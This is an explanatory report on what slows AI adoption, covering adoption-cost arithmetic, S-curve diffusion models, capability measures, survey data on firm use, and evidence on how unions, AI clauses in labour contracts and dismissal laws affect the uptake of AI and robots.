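# What slows the spread of AI: unions, regulation, organisations and chip supply

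## What does it take for an AI system to come into wide use?

The diffusion of artificial intelligence (AI) is the spread of its use through an economy. AI here mostly means large language models, which are programs that learn from vast amounts of text to write, calculate and code, and the agents that companies build on these models to carry out work over many steps. These systems can already do more than firms use them for. Part of this gap is due to friction, which is anything that keeps the use of AI below what its abilities and running cost alone would allow. Union contracts, safety rules, a company's attachment to its old way of working and chip shortages can all be frictions.

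### From invention to diffusion

People who disagree about the speed of AI are often talking about different stages of the same process. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes four stages. Invention is the development of new methods, such as language models. Innovation, or product development, turns a method into something that consumers and businesses can use. Adoption is when a person, team or firm decides to use it. Diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption rises, and for a disruptive technology it may require new company structures, norms and laws.

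Different things limit how fast each stage can go. Researchers can improve a method about as fast as they can run experiments on computers, but a product has to work in conditions its developers did not foresee. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool from the medical-software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions in testing partly reflected what doctors suspected.

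A product can reach every computer in a day, but adoption is limited by how quickly its users can change how they work. Much of what an organisation knows is also only in the heads of its staff, so each firm has to repeat some of the learning. Diffusion is slower still where the gains depend on rebuilding the workplace, as factory owners found with electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the whole sequence to take decades, but someone could accept the division into stages and still think that AI will shorten every stage.

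### The adoption condition

For a single firm the decision comes down to an inequality. The firm adopts AI for some task if

expected gain > running cost + switching cost + bargaining cost + compliance cost

and if, in addition, the use is legal and the computing power is available. The running cost is mostly inference, the work of running a trained model, as opposed to training it. Switching covers data, staff training and redesigned work. Bargaining covers whatever the firm must concede to employees, their representatives or anyone else who can hold up the change. Compliance covers tests, paperwork, insurance and legal advice. Some of these costs fall once and others every year, so the firm has to spread the one-off costs over the period for which it expects to use the system.

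Suppose an insurer could save €100,000 a year by having AI handle simple claims. Inference costs €20,000 a year, bargaining €15,000 and compliance €25,000. Switching to the AI system costs a one-off €150,000, or €30,000 a year over five years. The total is €90,000 a year, so the insurer comes out €10,000 ahead and adopts the system. If it expects a better system to make this one obsolete after three years, the switching cost rises to €50,000 a year and the total to €110,000, so it waits. Fast progress can therefore delay adoption, even though it eventually raises the gain from adopting.

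In the five-year case, only €20,000 of the invented €90,000 cost depends on the price of the model. A smaller insurer with the same costs and a gain of €60,000 would refuse the system even if inference were free, because the other €70,000 would still exceed its gain. Cheaper and better AI makes the condition easier to meet, but cheaper inference doesn't reduce the other costs.

### Four ways a friction can act

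Firms do not all meet the condition at once. The usual picture of how adoption adds up across an economy is the logistic curve, an S-shape with the formula

A(t) = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t0)))

A(t) is the share of firms that use the technology at time t. K is the ceiling that the share approaches, r sets the speed, and t0 is when adoption reaches half the ceiling. The curve follows from a simple model of imitation, in which new adoption per year equals r × A × (1 − A/K). Growth is slow at first because firms have few users to learn from, and slow at the end because few firms are left to persuade.

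The speed r determines how long adoption takes to rise from 10% to 90% of the ceiling. Adoption reaches 10% when r(t − t0) equals −ln 9 and 90% when it equals +ln 9, so the rise takes 2 ln 9 / r, or about 4.39/r years. That is about ten years when r is 0.44 and twenty when r is 0.22.

A friction can forbid adoption, delay it, make it more expensive or ration it. A permanent ban lowers K, because some firms will never adopt. A waiting period, such as an approval procedure, moves t0 later without otherwise changing the curve. An added cost lowers r, because fewer of the firms that see a neighbour succeed will find it worth following. Rationing, as in a chip shortage, temporarily caps adoption, and the cap rises with supply. The table shows a hypothetical example of each, for an economy where adoption would otherwise rise from 10% to 90% in ten years.

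| | Start | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No friction (K = 100%, r = 0.44) | 10% | 50% | 90% | 100% |
| Ban covering 40% of firms (K = 60%) | 6% | 30% | 54% | 60% |
| Three-year wait (t0 three years later) | 3% | 21% | 71% | 99% |
| Cost that halves r (same starting level) | 10% | 25% | 50% | 90% |
| Computing power for 10% of firms, doubling every three years | 10% | 32% | 90% | 100% |

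In year 5, each friction lowers adoption by a roughly similar amount, between 18 and 29 points. By year 20, the wait and the shortage have almost no effect, while the cost still lowers adoption by ten points and the ban by forty. Early adoption figures are therefore a poor guide to which friction is slowing adoption, or to how much it will matter in the long run.

Tying costs to r is a simplification. If the gain from AI grows every year and a fixed charge only delays the date on which each firm meets the condition, the charge moves t0, much as a waiting period does. A charge lowers r when it weakens the link from one user to the next, for instance because every new site has to pay for the same preparation again.

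### What AI can do now

Measuring the gap between AI's ability and its use requires a measure of ability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses the 50% time horizon. It gives models a large set of tasks, mainly in software, and times skilled people on the same tasks. A model's horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes half the time. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025, and it now doubles about every 3.6 months.

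The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so 27 hours might be 12 or 62. The difficulty of extending the horizon also varies with task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that thirty-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. If anything, this makes the recent gains more impressive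 than the early ones.

The kind of task matters more for the economy. Epoch AI, a research group, found the recent acceleration in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can train models against the check. METR also tested models on tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

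In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam (2026) compared horizons estimated from benchmark scores with records of real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that difference may come from which jobs staff choose to hand over, so it does not measure ability alone. But it suggests that the gap between test results and everyday use exists partly because models cannot yet do some work reliably in a real workplace, and not only because of barriers to adoption.

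### How many firms and workers use it

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a rotating sample of businesses whether they used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. The share that said yes rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in the survey that ended on 4 October 2026, according to Bureau results collected in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Large firms are more likely to use AI. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, Willison (2026) calculated recent averages of 40.7% for firms with 250 or more employees and 23.3% for those with one to four.

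Eurostat found that 20.0% of European enterprises used AI in 2025, up from 7.7% in 2021 (data.europa.eu). The share ranged from 42.0% in Denmark to 5.2% in Romania (Cyprus Mail, 2025). National statistics offices have since published higher figures for 2026. Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) gives 37% for Germany, up from 26% a year earlier, and Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) gives 55% for Finland, up 17 points in a year. The German figure leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees, while well over half of American firms have fewer than five, so it does not show that Germany is far ahead of the United States.

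Other surveys give very different figures for AI use in the same country at the same time. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, compares three from late 2025. The Census Bureau found that 18% of firms used AI. A household survey found that 41% of the workforce used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, for work. A survey of executives implied that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that used AI. Allen thinks the largest cause of the differences is what each survey counts. Big firms use AI more, so a survey that weights firms by their number of employees gives a higher figure than one that counts a five-person shop and a supermarket chain equally.

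*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, weighted the Bureau's own survey answers by employment, which raised the rate from 18% to 32%. That closes less than a quarter of the gap to 78%, so the rest has to come from the other differences Allen lists, including the wording of the question, who answers it, and how minor a use people think is worth reporting.

The wording of a survey question can greatly change the measured rate of AI use. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked only about AI in "producing goods or services". When it broadened the question to any business function, the rate jumped from about 10% to about 18% (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). That jump was larger than the whole rise over the following eleven months. In October 2026, after an executive order, the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence or SI" and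 kept the old name in brackets. This change had little effect, and the next two results were 24.2% and 25.0%.

In Germany, the industry association Bitkom reports that 57% of firms use AI, while the official statistics office reports 37%. One reason for the gap is that Bitkom surveys only firms with at least 20 employees, as dpa-AFX's *Mehrheit der Unternehmen nutzt KI* (2026) notes. Even so, nine in ten firms in Bitkom's *Erstmals nutzt die Mehrheit der Unternehmen KI* (2026) described themselves as only at the beginning. St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) counts payments instead, and reports that more than half of American businesses were paying for an AI product or service by September 2026. A business that pays for AI may still use it very little.

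Most of these figures share that weakness, because they record whether someone uses AI and not how much. Measured in hours, the economy is much nearer the bottom of the curve than the counts of firms suggest. In the household survey that Allen cites, 35% of the workforce had used generative AI for work in the previous week, but only 12% had done so daily. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports a lower weekly figure, 28% of employees, from Gallup and its partners almost a year later. The gap probably reflects differences between the two surveys more than any decline in use. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. It found that 69% of firms used AI, though the executives themselves used it for an average of an hour and a half a week. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an older estimate that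 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

The counts allow a rough estimate of speed. If every American firm will eventually use AI, so that K is 100%, the Census figures from November 2025 to October 2026 imply an r of about 0.5 a year, and just under nine years to go from 10% to 90%. Germany's figures for the last year give almost the same r. For the EU as a whole, r was about 0.2 between 2021 and 2024 and close to 0.5 in the year after, so the speed can change. The data also don't determine the ceiling. A K of 60% with an r of 0.6 fits the two American figures equally well, and by October 2028 the two curves would be only five points apart, at 47% and 42%.

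## Do unions keep automation out?

A union can change what an employer has to concede before using an AI system (the bargaining cost in the adoption condition), but not what the system costs to run. The best-known economic theory predicts that unions keep machines out, while other theories predict that unions lead employers to adopt them sooner. Most of the evidence comes from Europe, where workplaces with employee representatives use about as much new technology as those without them. That result may not apply to American unions, which usually bargain over pay firm by firm, or to contracts that forbid particular machines.

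### How a union can deter investment

The theory that unions keep machines out rests on hold-up, a firm's reluctance to invest when others can claim part of the return after it has spent the money. Suppose a machine costs 100 and returns 150. Once the firm has installed it, the union demands higher wages and wins 40% of the return, or 60. The firm keeps 90, which is 10 less than it paid. A firm that foresees this does not buy the machine, and both sides lose the profit of 50 they could have shared.

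In general the firm buys only if

(1 − s) × R > C

where R is the return, C the cost and s the union's share of the return. With these numbers, s has to be below one third. The trouble comes from the timing of the bargain. If the union agreed in advance to take 40% of the profit, it would get 20 and the firm would keep 130, so both would gain. But a contract that lasts three or four years does not settle what the union will ask for in the next one.

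A union can take less from a firm that can resell its machine. If the firm could resell it for 80, the union could bargain only over the other 70. The union would win 28 and the firm would keep 122, so the firm would buy the machine.

This matters for AI because most firms rent it. The insurer in the earlier example can cancel its €20,000 a year of inference, but it cannot recover the €150,000 it spent on switching. After inference and compliance costs, the system brings in €55,000 a year, or €275,000 over five years. If the staff later won 40% of that, the insurer would keep €165,000, which is more than it spent on switching. If they won half, it would keep €137,500 and lose money by switching. Hold-up can therefore deter a firm from using AI, mainly by discouraging it from spending money on the switch.

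Hold-up also depends on workers being able to withhold something the machine needs. An ordinary machine is useless if its operators refuse to work. Belloc, Burdin and Landini (2020) point out in *Robots and Worker Voice* that this threat is weaker against a robot that runs with few operators or none. It is also weaker against an AI agent that handles claims alone, but not against an assistant that employees can choose not to use.

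Employee representatives can also slow a purchase without taking any of the return on it, because consultation takes time. In Germany, a works council is an elected body of employees with legal rights to be informed, consulted or asked for consent on workplace changes. Management needs its consent for technology that monitors employees' behaviour or performance (Genz, Bellmann and Matthes, 2018, *Do German Works Councils Counter or Foster the Implementation of Digital Technologies?*). Genz and colleagues argue that this amounts to a veto over much digital equipment, because connected machines record what their users do. AI tools that log each employee's requests raise the same issue.

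### How a union can speed automation up

Higher wages make it more profitable to replace labour. If a task costs 100 in wages and a machine could do it for 110, the firm keeps the worker. If a union raises the wage by 15%, the machine becomes cheaper than the worker. But higher wages also raise the firm's prices and reduce its sales, so it needs less of both labour and machinery. The net effect on automation depends on which of these two effects is larger.

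Employers may also automate to escape conflict. Belloc and colleagues trace this idea to Marx, who wrote that strikes in England regularly led to new machines, including a spinning machine that put rebellious spinners out of work. A related argument is that people are easier than machines to move between tasks or to do without when demand falls, so a union that prevents this removes one reason to employ them.

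The more optimistic theory is that employees' voice, meaning their ability to raise problems and influence decisions, can help firms automate. Staff know which steps of a process go wrong and which exceptions matter, but they may keep this to themselves if they expect the firm to use it to cut jobs. Representatives can bargain for some protection in exchange for that knowledge, press for training, and tell colleagues that a change is safe. If this works, the cost of switching falls and the firm gets more use out of the new machine.

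The theories can all be right in different places, but they have different consequences for workers. When a union raises wages and employers respond by bringing in machines, some of its members lose their jobs, whereas giving workers a say through their union should lead to retraining.

### Do workplaces with representatives use fewer machines?

*Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice* (Belloc, Burdin and Landini, 2023) makes the widest comparison, using a 2019 survey of managers at more than 20,000 establishments with at least ten employees in 28 European countries. About a quarter of the establishments had a union, a works council or a similar body. After allowing for country, industry, size and other differences, these establishments were 1.4 percentage points more likely than the others to use robots and 3.8 points more likely to use digital tools for analysing data. The gap for robots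 is about a fifth of the share of all establishments that used them (7%), and the gap for digital tools is about a twelfth of the share that used those (45%).

This is a correlation, and a well-run firm may have both good labour relations and modern equipment. In the 2020 version of the study, Belloc and colleagues tried to address this by using the fact that national or industry wage agreements make workplace representation more likely, and they still found the link with robots. But such agreements may also raise wages, which would encourage automation regardless of workplace representation.

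Where managers said that worker representatives had a moderate or great influence on training, establishments were 2.9 percentage points more likely to use robots and 8.0 points more likely to use the digital tools than those with no representatives. Where representatives had little influence on training, the differences were 0.9 and 1.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The link was also stronger in countries that set wages centrally, where local representatives can do little about pay. Both patterns fit the explanation that representatives give workers a say better than the explanation that they raise wages. Causation could still run the other way, since a firm installing new equipment has more training to discuss.

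Italy offers a better test, because employers there must accept a representative body if workers ask for one, but only in firms with more than 15 employees. Belloc and colleagues compared firms just above and just below that size, which should otherwise be much alike. Representation raised the share of firms investing in digital tools, such as data analytics and cybersecurity, by 6 percentage points, though this result changes with the statistical method. It had no clear effect on investment in robots, but barely 1% of the firms in the panel had made any, so the test could easily have missed an effect. Rules on dismissal and on wage support for firms in crisis also change at 15 employees, so representation may not explain the whole difference. Reforms had already narrowed the gap in dismissal rules, however.

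Genz and colleagues found the opposite relationship in Germany. In a 2016 survey, managers rated their plant's digital equipment against the rest of their industry on a scale from 1 to 10. Plants with works councils did better in the raw answers, and only 11% of them had not considered digital technology at all, against 27% of plants without councils. But large plants are more likely to have both a council and modern equipment. Among similar plants, managers rated the equipment at 5.8 where there was a council and 6.1 where there was not.

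The gap disappeared at plants where every job was physically demanding. The ratings there were 5.7 with a council and 5.6 without. Councils may welcome machines that spare people heavy lifting, but only 46 plants were of this kind, and the pattern faded when Genz and colleagues matched plants more closely. They draw no causal conclusion from any of these results, since workers might, for example, elect a council because they have heard that a restructuring is coming. But the main result stayed much the same among plants founded before 1996 that either had no council or had elected one before that year.

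The Italian and German results conflict less than their signs suggest. One study measured whether a firm had invested, and the other measured how well equipped its managers thought it was. A gap of 0.3 on a ten-point scale is also small. Plants with councils are not far behind, as they would be if employee representatives routinely kept technology out. These studies could still miss a delay, because a single survey cannot distinguish a plant that will never install a system from one that will install it two years later. A two-year delay also matters more for AI than it did for robots, because AI changes faster.

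These studies are a weaker test of hold-up than they seem, because German works councils have no mandate to bargain over wages directly. They therefore lack the main tool that American unions could use to claim the return on a machine. Belloc and colleagues review older studies of ordinary capital spending. Several found that unions reduce investment, especially in industries where firms cannot recover the money, but others found no such effect.

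The link between strikes and automation varies with a country's labour relations. *The robots strike back?* (2026) covers 14 European countries from 1992 to 2017 and finds no conclusive evidence that strikes in themselves predict the use of robots. Where the law leaves labour relations largely to the market, more strikes were correlated with more automation, which is consistent with employers trying to escape conflict. In countries with more regulated and cooperative labour relations, more strikes were correlated with slower automation.

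### What happens to workers after the robots arrive

Representation has a clearer effect on who keeps their job. Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025), in *Organized Labor Versus Robots?*, followed production workers at German plants that installed their first robots between 2015 and 2018. They matched each worker with a similar one at a plant without robots, separately for plants with and without works councils. The sample had 17,721 workers at 718 plants.

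The arrival of robots made workers about 4 percentage points more likely to stay with their employer at plants with a council, but not at plants without one. This is a large effect, since only about 12% of workers overall had left their plant after three years. Councils also protected the wages of workers in routine manual jobs, who took pay cuts only at plants without a council. The difference was around 3.5%. Older workers gained most in employment, because they found it hardest to get another job.

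Councils protected existing staff mainly where replacement workers were easy to find, because employers kept their staff anyway where labour was scarce. Plants with councils also hired fewer new people around the time they introduced robots, while total employment changed much as it did at other plants. Protecting existing staff therefore partly meant fewer jobs for outsiders.

The design is stronger than a comparison of plants at one date, because Findeisen and colleagues could check that the matched workers' careers ran in parallel before the robots arrived. But it does not show what would happen if a randomly chosen plant got a council, since plants with councils differ in many ways from plants without them.

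Findeisen and colleagues also compared the plants themselves, using a smaller sample and without claiming to show cause and effect. Before the robots arrived, the share of workers in training was about 5 percentage points higher at plants with councils than at plants without. The gap rose to 14.5 points during adoption and then fell to 7. Output per worker was about 12% higher at plants with councils before the robots arrived and 30% higher afterwards. These plants did not have more robots per worker, but they had more of the large, fast robots that must be fenced off.

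One explanation is that works councils make layoffs expensive, so a robot must bring a larger gain to be worth buying. Marginal projects then drop out, which raises the average gain from those that remain. If so, plants with councils should adopt robots less often than plants without them, but Findeisen and colleagues found no difference. Either few projects are marginal, or the councils' help with training makes up for the ones that drop out.

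*Mitigating the impact of robotisation on the European labour markets* (2026), in the *Journal of Industrial Relations*, is the largest study in this field. It also looks at consequences, using data on 24.5 million workers in 15 countries to examine whether unions soften the effects of robots that firms have already installed. It therefore cannot show whether unions keep robots out.

### Selling consent and refusing it

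All these averages combine workplaces where representatives welcomed a machine with workplaces where they fought it. Contracts show more directly what a union can do when it has the power to keep a machine out.

The classic case is the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement of 1960 between the longshoremen's union on the US West Coast and the shipping employers. Work rules limited how much cargo a sling could carry and required more men in a gang than the job needed. The union gave up most of these rules and let the employers bring in machines. In return, the employers paid about $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund for early retirement and guaranteed earnings. They also promised not to lay off fully registered men because of the machines, but this promise did not cover casual workers.

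The two sides avoided hold-up by fixing the union's share before the employers invested, so the employers knew what their machines would cost them. Cargo volumes grew in the following years, which made the job guarantee cheap to keep. The same promise would cost employers much more in a shrinking industry.

A promise of no layoffs mostly delays the savings from automation, because the firm has to wait for people to leave. Among the German production workers that Findeisen and colleagues followed, 12% left within three years. At that rate, a plant that could automate the work of a fifth of its staff would need just over five years to cut those jobs without dismissing anyone. The wait is much shorter where turnover is higher, as in call centres.

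Dockworkers on the East and Gulf Coasts have refused to give up their ban on full automation. After a three-day strike in October 2024, they won a contract that runs until 2030, raises wages by about 62% and continues the ban on fully automated terminals and equipment. Employers may use semi-automated cranes, but only with agreed staffing. The ban applies for the length of the contract, however much the technology improves. The union could get these terms because a single contract covers container ports from Maine to Texas, which leaves shippers few ways to avoid those ports. Its power to strike also depends on ports still needing people to move cargo.

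### Consent and notice in AI contracts

The 2023 contract for Hollywood's writers, which followed a strike of nearly five months, let studios use AI but removed much of the saving. Studios could not treat AI output as an author's writing or as source material. Writers usually earn less for adapting existing material than for starting from nothing. If a studio gave a writer an AI-generated script, it had to disclose this and pay as if the writer had started without it. Studios also could not require writers to use AI.

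The actors' union SAG-AFTRA negotiated terms that bar studios from replacing an actor with an AI replica without the actor's consent, according to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026). Actors can therefore charge for their consent, and studios will pay if the replica is worth more to them than the price. This kind of effect is hard to see in adoption figures because studios still use the technology, but less often and at a higher cost.

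Many newer clauses require the employer to give notice and negotiate. ZeniMax, a video game company owned by Microsoft, must inform the union and bargain before it introduces new AI tools, and the tools must support workers instead of replacing them. The NewsGuild, which represents journalists, has 85 to 90 contracts that mention AI. Its dispute with Politico shows that such clauses can be effective, but also that an employer may ignore them until somebody enforces them. Axios reports that Politico's newsroom introduced AI tools without the union's permission and that the tools made errors. The union took the case to arbitration, and management then dismantled the tools.

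A duty to negotiate is a small burden if both sides expect to agree, but a much larger one if each new tool starts a dispute. Because AI products change every few months, a clause written for one large purchase, such as a crane, could apply to software dozens of times a year, depending on how an arbitrator defines a "new" tool.

### Joint decisions at Kaiser Permanente

The most ambitious American attempt to share decisions about AI is at Kaiser Permanente, a health insurer and hospital group with more than 240,000 employees. In August 2025 its negotiators agreed terms on AI with the Alliance of Health Care Unions, which represents about 62,000 of those employees. Kochan, Kelly and Minster observed the talks and discuss them in *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (2026). Kochan had presented both sides with a framework for involving workers before the talks, so he had helped to shape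 the process they were studying.

The main disagreement was about timing. The unions wanted a say from the moment managers define a problem and start looking for a solution. Management replied that early decisions often involve confidential or financial matters and that different parts of the company make them separately. When the unions proposed joining the existing technology committees, management objected on similar grounds. After more than 150 hours of talks, the negotiators agreed to create a new task force of five union and five management members. They also gave a larger role to Kaiser's roughly 3,500 local teams of staff and managers, which will suggest uses for AI.

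None of this gives the unions a veto. The task force can discuss plans, recommend changes and advise on training. The statement of principles includes a promise that AI will complement clinical judgment, but Kochan and colleagues note that it does not set clear, enforceable limits. Kaiser must tell the union about AI that monitors productivity or performance, and disputes about this go through the local contract. The agreement, *AI and Technology* (Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions, 2025), even lists "accelerated" implementation of AI among the expected outcomes.

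Pay caused far more trouble than AI. The unions struck for five days in October 2025, and one struck for four weeks in early 2026. They eventually accepted the 21.5% rise over four years that Kaiser had offered in October. Kaiser had meanwhile ended national bargaining, so the AI terms became an addendum to each local contract. In April, Holmes and Peasnall (2026) told Kaiser's staff in *Alliance union agreements ratified* that employees had approved 52 of these contracts.

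The agreement relies on giving workers a say, and the talks gave some support for that approach. MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente's AI labor deal* (2026) reports that front-line workers were more receptive to AI when union representatives they knew personally reassured them. That could save Kaiser some of the effort of persuading workers. It is not yet known whether the agreement speeds up adoption, since the task force did not have to be in place until 120 days after ratification. Other employers may find the agreement harder to copy, because Kaiser has had a formal partnership with its unions for 29 years, longer than any comparable American employer.

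### How many workers a union contract can protect

American unions represented about 16.5 million workers in 2025, or 11.2% of the total, according to Axios. Even if all their contracts banned AI completely, up to about 89% of workers could still use it. Real contracts rarely go that far, and most do not mention AI.

Union coverage is also lowest where current AI is most useful. Unions represent 4.4% of workers in computer occupations and 1.1% in finance, compared with about 36% in education, training and libraries. Programming is among the tasks AI has improved at fastest, and hardly any American programmers have a union contract that could slow the adoption of AI. A small union can still affect many people outside it if other industries depend on its members' work, as many do on the work of dockworkers.

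In Germany, 41% of workers had a works council in 2015, according to Findeisen and colleagues. The share was 9% in plants with five to 50 employees and 89% in those with more than 500. Large firms also use AI more, so a German works council is much more likely than an American union to be present when a firm introduces AI, though the council has less say over pay.

Competition can eliminate jobs that a union contract protects from automation. Suppose AI cuts costs by a fifth at a non-union firm, while a rival's union contract keeps the technology out. Customers move to the cheaper firm, and the contract covers fewer jobs each year even though nobody has broken it. The threat is smaller where one agreement binds all the main competitors, as at the East Coast ports and the big Hollywood studios.

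There is similar evidence on robots. *Robots Replacing Trade Unions* (Agnolin, Anelli and colleagues, 2025) estimated the share of workers in a union, by region and industry, in 15 western European countries between 2002 and 2018. Union membership fell in regions more exposed to robots, but there was no clear pattern of decline within the exposed industries. Employment had moved from industries with strong unions to industries with weak ones. Automation can therefore reduce union membership even when unions have not lost a dispute over it.

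Unions need industry-wide agreements or legislation to reach firms where they have no members. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* (2026), written with the technology arm of the American union federation, calls on lawmakers to strengthen collective bargaining. Congress has made little progress on bargaining law or AI at work. Unions have had more success with state and city governments, where drivers' unions have lobbied against robotaxis.

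## Do rules on dismissing workers slow AI adoption?

Employment protection laws make dismissing workers slow, costly or subject to approval, for instance by requiring a valid reason, notice, severance pay or talks before a mass layoff. They cover many workers who have no union. In the adoption condition, these laws raise the one-off cost of switching to AI whenever the switch means cutting jobs.

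Researchers usually measure employment protection with an index from the OECD, an organisation of mainly rich countries. The index runs from 0 to 6, with higher scores for stricter rules, and covers individual dismissals, collective dismissals and temporary contracts. Temporary contracts let a firm staff a project that might fail without facing the dismissal rules if it does. The OECD's *Recent trends in employment protection legislation* reports that governments have tended to tighten the rules on these contracts since the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, which makes them harder to use in this way.

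### Why uncertain projects suffer most

Suppose a project costs 10 and has an even chance of returning 30 or nothing. If it succeeds, the firm no longer needs ten of its workers. If dismissing them is free, the project's expected value is 0.5 × 30 − 10 = 5. If each dismissal costs 0.2, success returns 28 after dismissal costs, and the expected value falls to 4. If each costs 1.5, success returns only 15, the expected value is −2.5, and the firm does not try the project.

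In general the firm goes ahead if

p × (R − n × d) > C

where p is the chance of success, R the return, n the number of jobs cut, d the cost of each dismissal and C the cost of trying. With these numbers, d has to be below 1. A firm that was certain of success could bear a d of up to 2, and at 1.5 the project would still be worth +5. The uncertain project fails first because the firm has to pay for its failures out of its successes. Dismissal costs shrink the successes, while a failure still costs 10.

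The firm may also have to dismiss workers if the project fails. If it hired three people to run the system, having to let them go reduces the project's value by another 2.25 at the higher dismissal cost.

The number of jobs affected matters as much as the cost of each dismissal. Moving a firm's files to a cloud service affects almost no jobs, so dismissal rules hardly matter. They matter more when an AI system takes over most of the work of a claims department. Even then, the firm can retrain people or wait for them to leave, so strict rules only delay some projects.

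### Large firms in strict countries

In *Employment protection, adjustment costs, and technology adoption* (2026), Canton, an economist at the European Commission, looked for this pattern by combining a 2025 survey of nearly 15,000 firms in Europe and beyond with the OECD's index for collective dismissals. He allowed for differences in productivity, industry, size, exports and how easily firms could find skilled staff.

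Firms in countries with stricter dismissal rules were less likely to use AI. In *Nederlandse ontslagbescherming kan adoptie van AI vertragen* (2026), a Dutch summary of the work, Canton reports that a one-unit rise in strictness was associated with a 9.5-point lower chance of using AI. For cloud computing, the difference was 1.9 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Canton argues that AI forces a firm to reorganise, whereas the firm can add more modular digital tools without moving many people around.

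One of his own results fits this explanation badly. The difference for digital security was 9.9 points, slightly larger than for AI, although security software rarely changes anyone's job. Firms in countries with strict dismissal laws may adopt new technology more slowly for other reasons, such as the quality of management, which Bick and co-authors have related to AI adoption. Surveying 15,000 firms doesn't help much with this problem, because dismissal law varies only between countries and the survey therefore has only as many examples of the law as it has countries.

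The pattern by firm size supports Canton's explanation better. AI use rises more steeply with firm size in countries with looser rules, while AI use among small and medium-sized firms varies much less between countries. Large firms have more departments to rebuild and are more likely to trigger the rules on collective dismissal, which apply only when an employer dismisses many people at once. Canton estimates that restructuring costs about 2.6 years' pay for each worker affected in the Netherlands, and far more in southern Europe.

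Canton also built a model in which restructuring costs raise the productivity a firm needs for adoption to be profitable. If those costs grow with the size of the firm, even some of the most productive large firms are better off not adopting. The harm would extend beyond those firms, because developers have less reason to create a technology that their largest customers won't buy.

As with AI, stricter dismissal law went with fewer industrial robots in 19 Western countries between 2006 and 2016 (Traverso, Vatiero and Zaninotto, 2022). Belloc and colleagues linked workplace representation to more robots. The two findings are compatible because representatives can offer an employer something in return for job security, whereas employers get nothing in return for obeying a dismissal law.

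### Comparing industries within a country

A better test would remove all other differences between countries such as Denmark and Italy. Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, attempted this for 15 EU countries and 24 industries, using Eurostat's surveys of AI use from 2021 to 2025. They reasoned that dismissal rules should matter most in industries with high job turnover. Turnover is higher in hotels and restaurants than in most factories. If dismissal rules slow AI adoption, hotels should trail factories in AI use by more in countries with strict rules than in countries with lenient ones.

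Cette and colleagues therefore multiplied each country's employment protection score by each industry's rate of job turnover in the United States, where European law could not have influenced it. Their statistical model removed average differences between countries, industries and years, so a general Italian reluctance to use computers, for example, would not affect the result.

They found no clear link between dismissal rules and the share of firms that used no AI. But where rules were strict and turnover was high, fewer firms used at least three types of AI, such as text analysis, speech recognition and machine learning. This makes sense if firms can try one tool without dismissing anyone and have to reorganise only when they use AI widely. The results also suggest that some of the gap in basic AI use that Canton found comes from other differences between countries.

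The table compares this result with others from the study. Each figure is the change, in standard deviations, in the share of firms using at least three types of AI when a factor rises by one standard deviation. A standard deviation measures how widely values typically spread around their average. Evidence is "strong" if significant at the 1% level and "weak" if significant only at the 10% level.

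| Factor | Change in extensive AI use | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Digital-market rules, in industries that rely on digital skills | −0.79 | Weak |
| Dismissal rules, in industries with high turnover | −0.54 | Strong |
| Missing data or expertise, incompatible systems, or no use for AI | −0.12 | Strong |
| Rules that limit competition among suppliers | −0.08 | Weak |
| Investment in management and organisation | +0.18 | Strong |
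| Computer training and specialists | +0.20 | Strong |

The table is a poor guide to which obstacle matters most, because its figures are not really comparable. One standard deviation in the dismissal measure corresponds to a fall of six percentage points in extensive AI use, which averaged only 7.6% in the sample. That fall is more than four times the figure for missing data and expertise. However, most of the variation in the dismissal measure comes from some countries being stricter overall and some industries having higher turnover overall, and the method deliberately removes both. A rough calculation from the study's summary statistics suggests that less than a sixth of a standard deviation remains, which corresponds to a fall of about 0.9 points. The other factors also lose some of their variation, but by different amounts.

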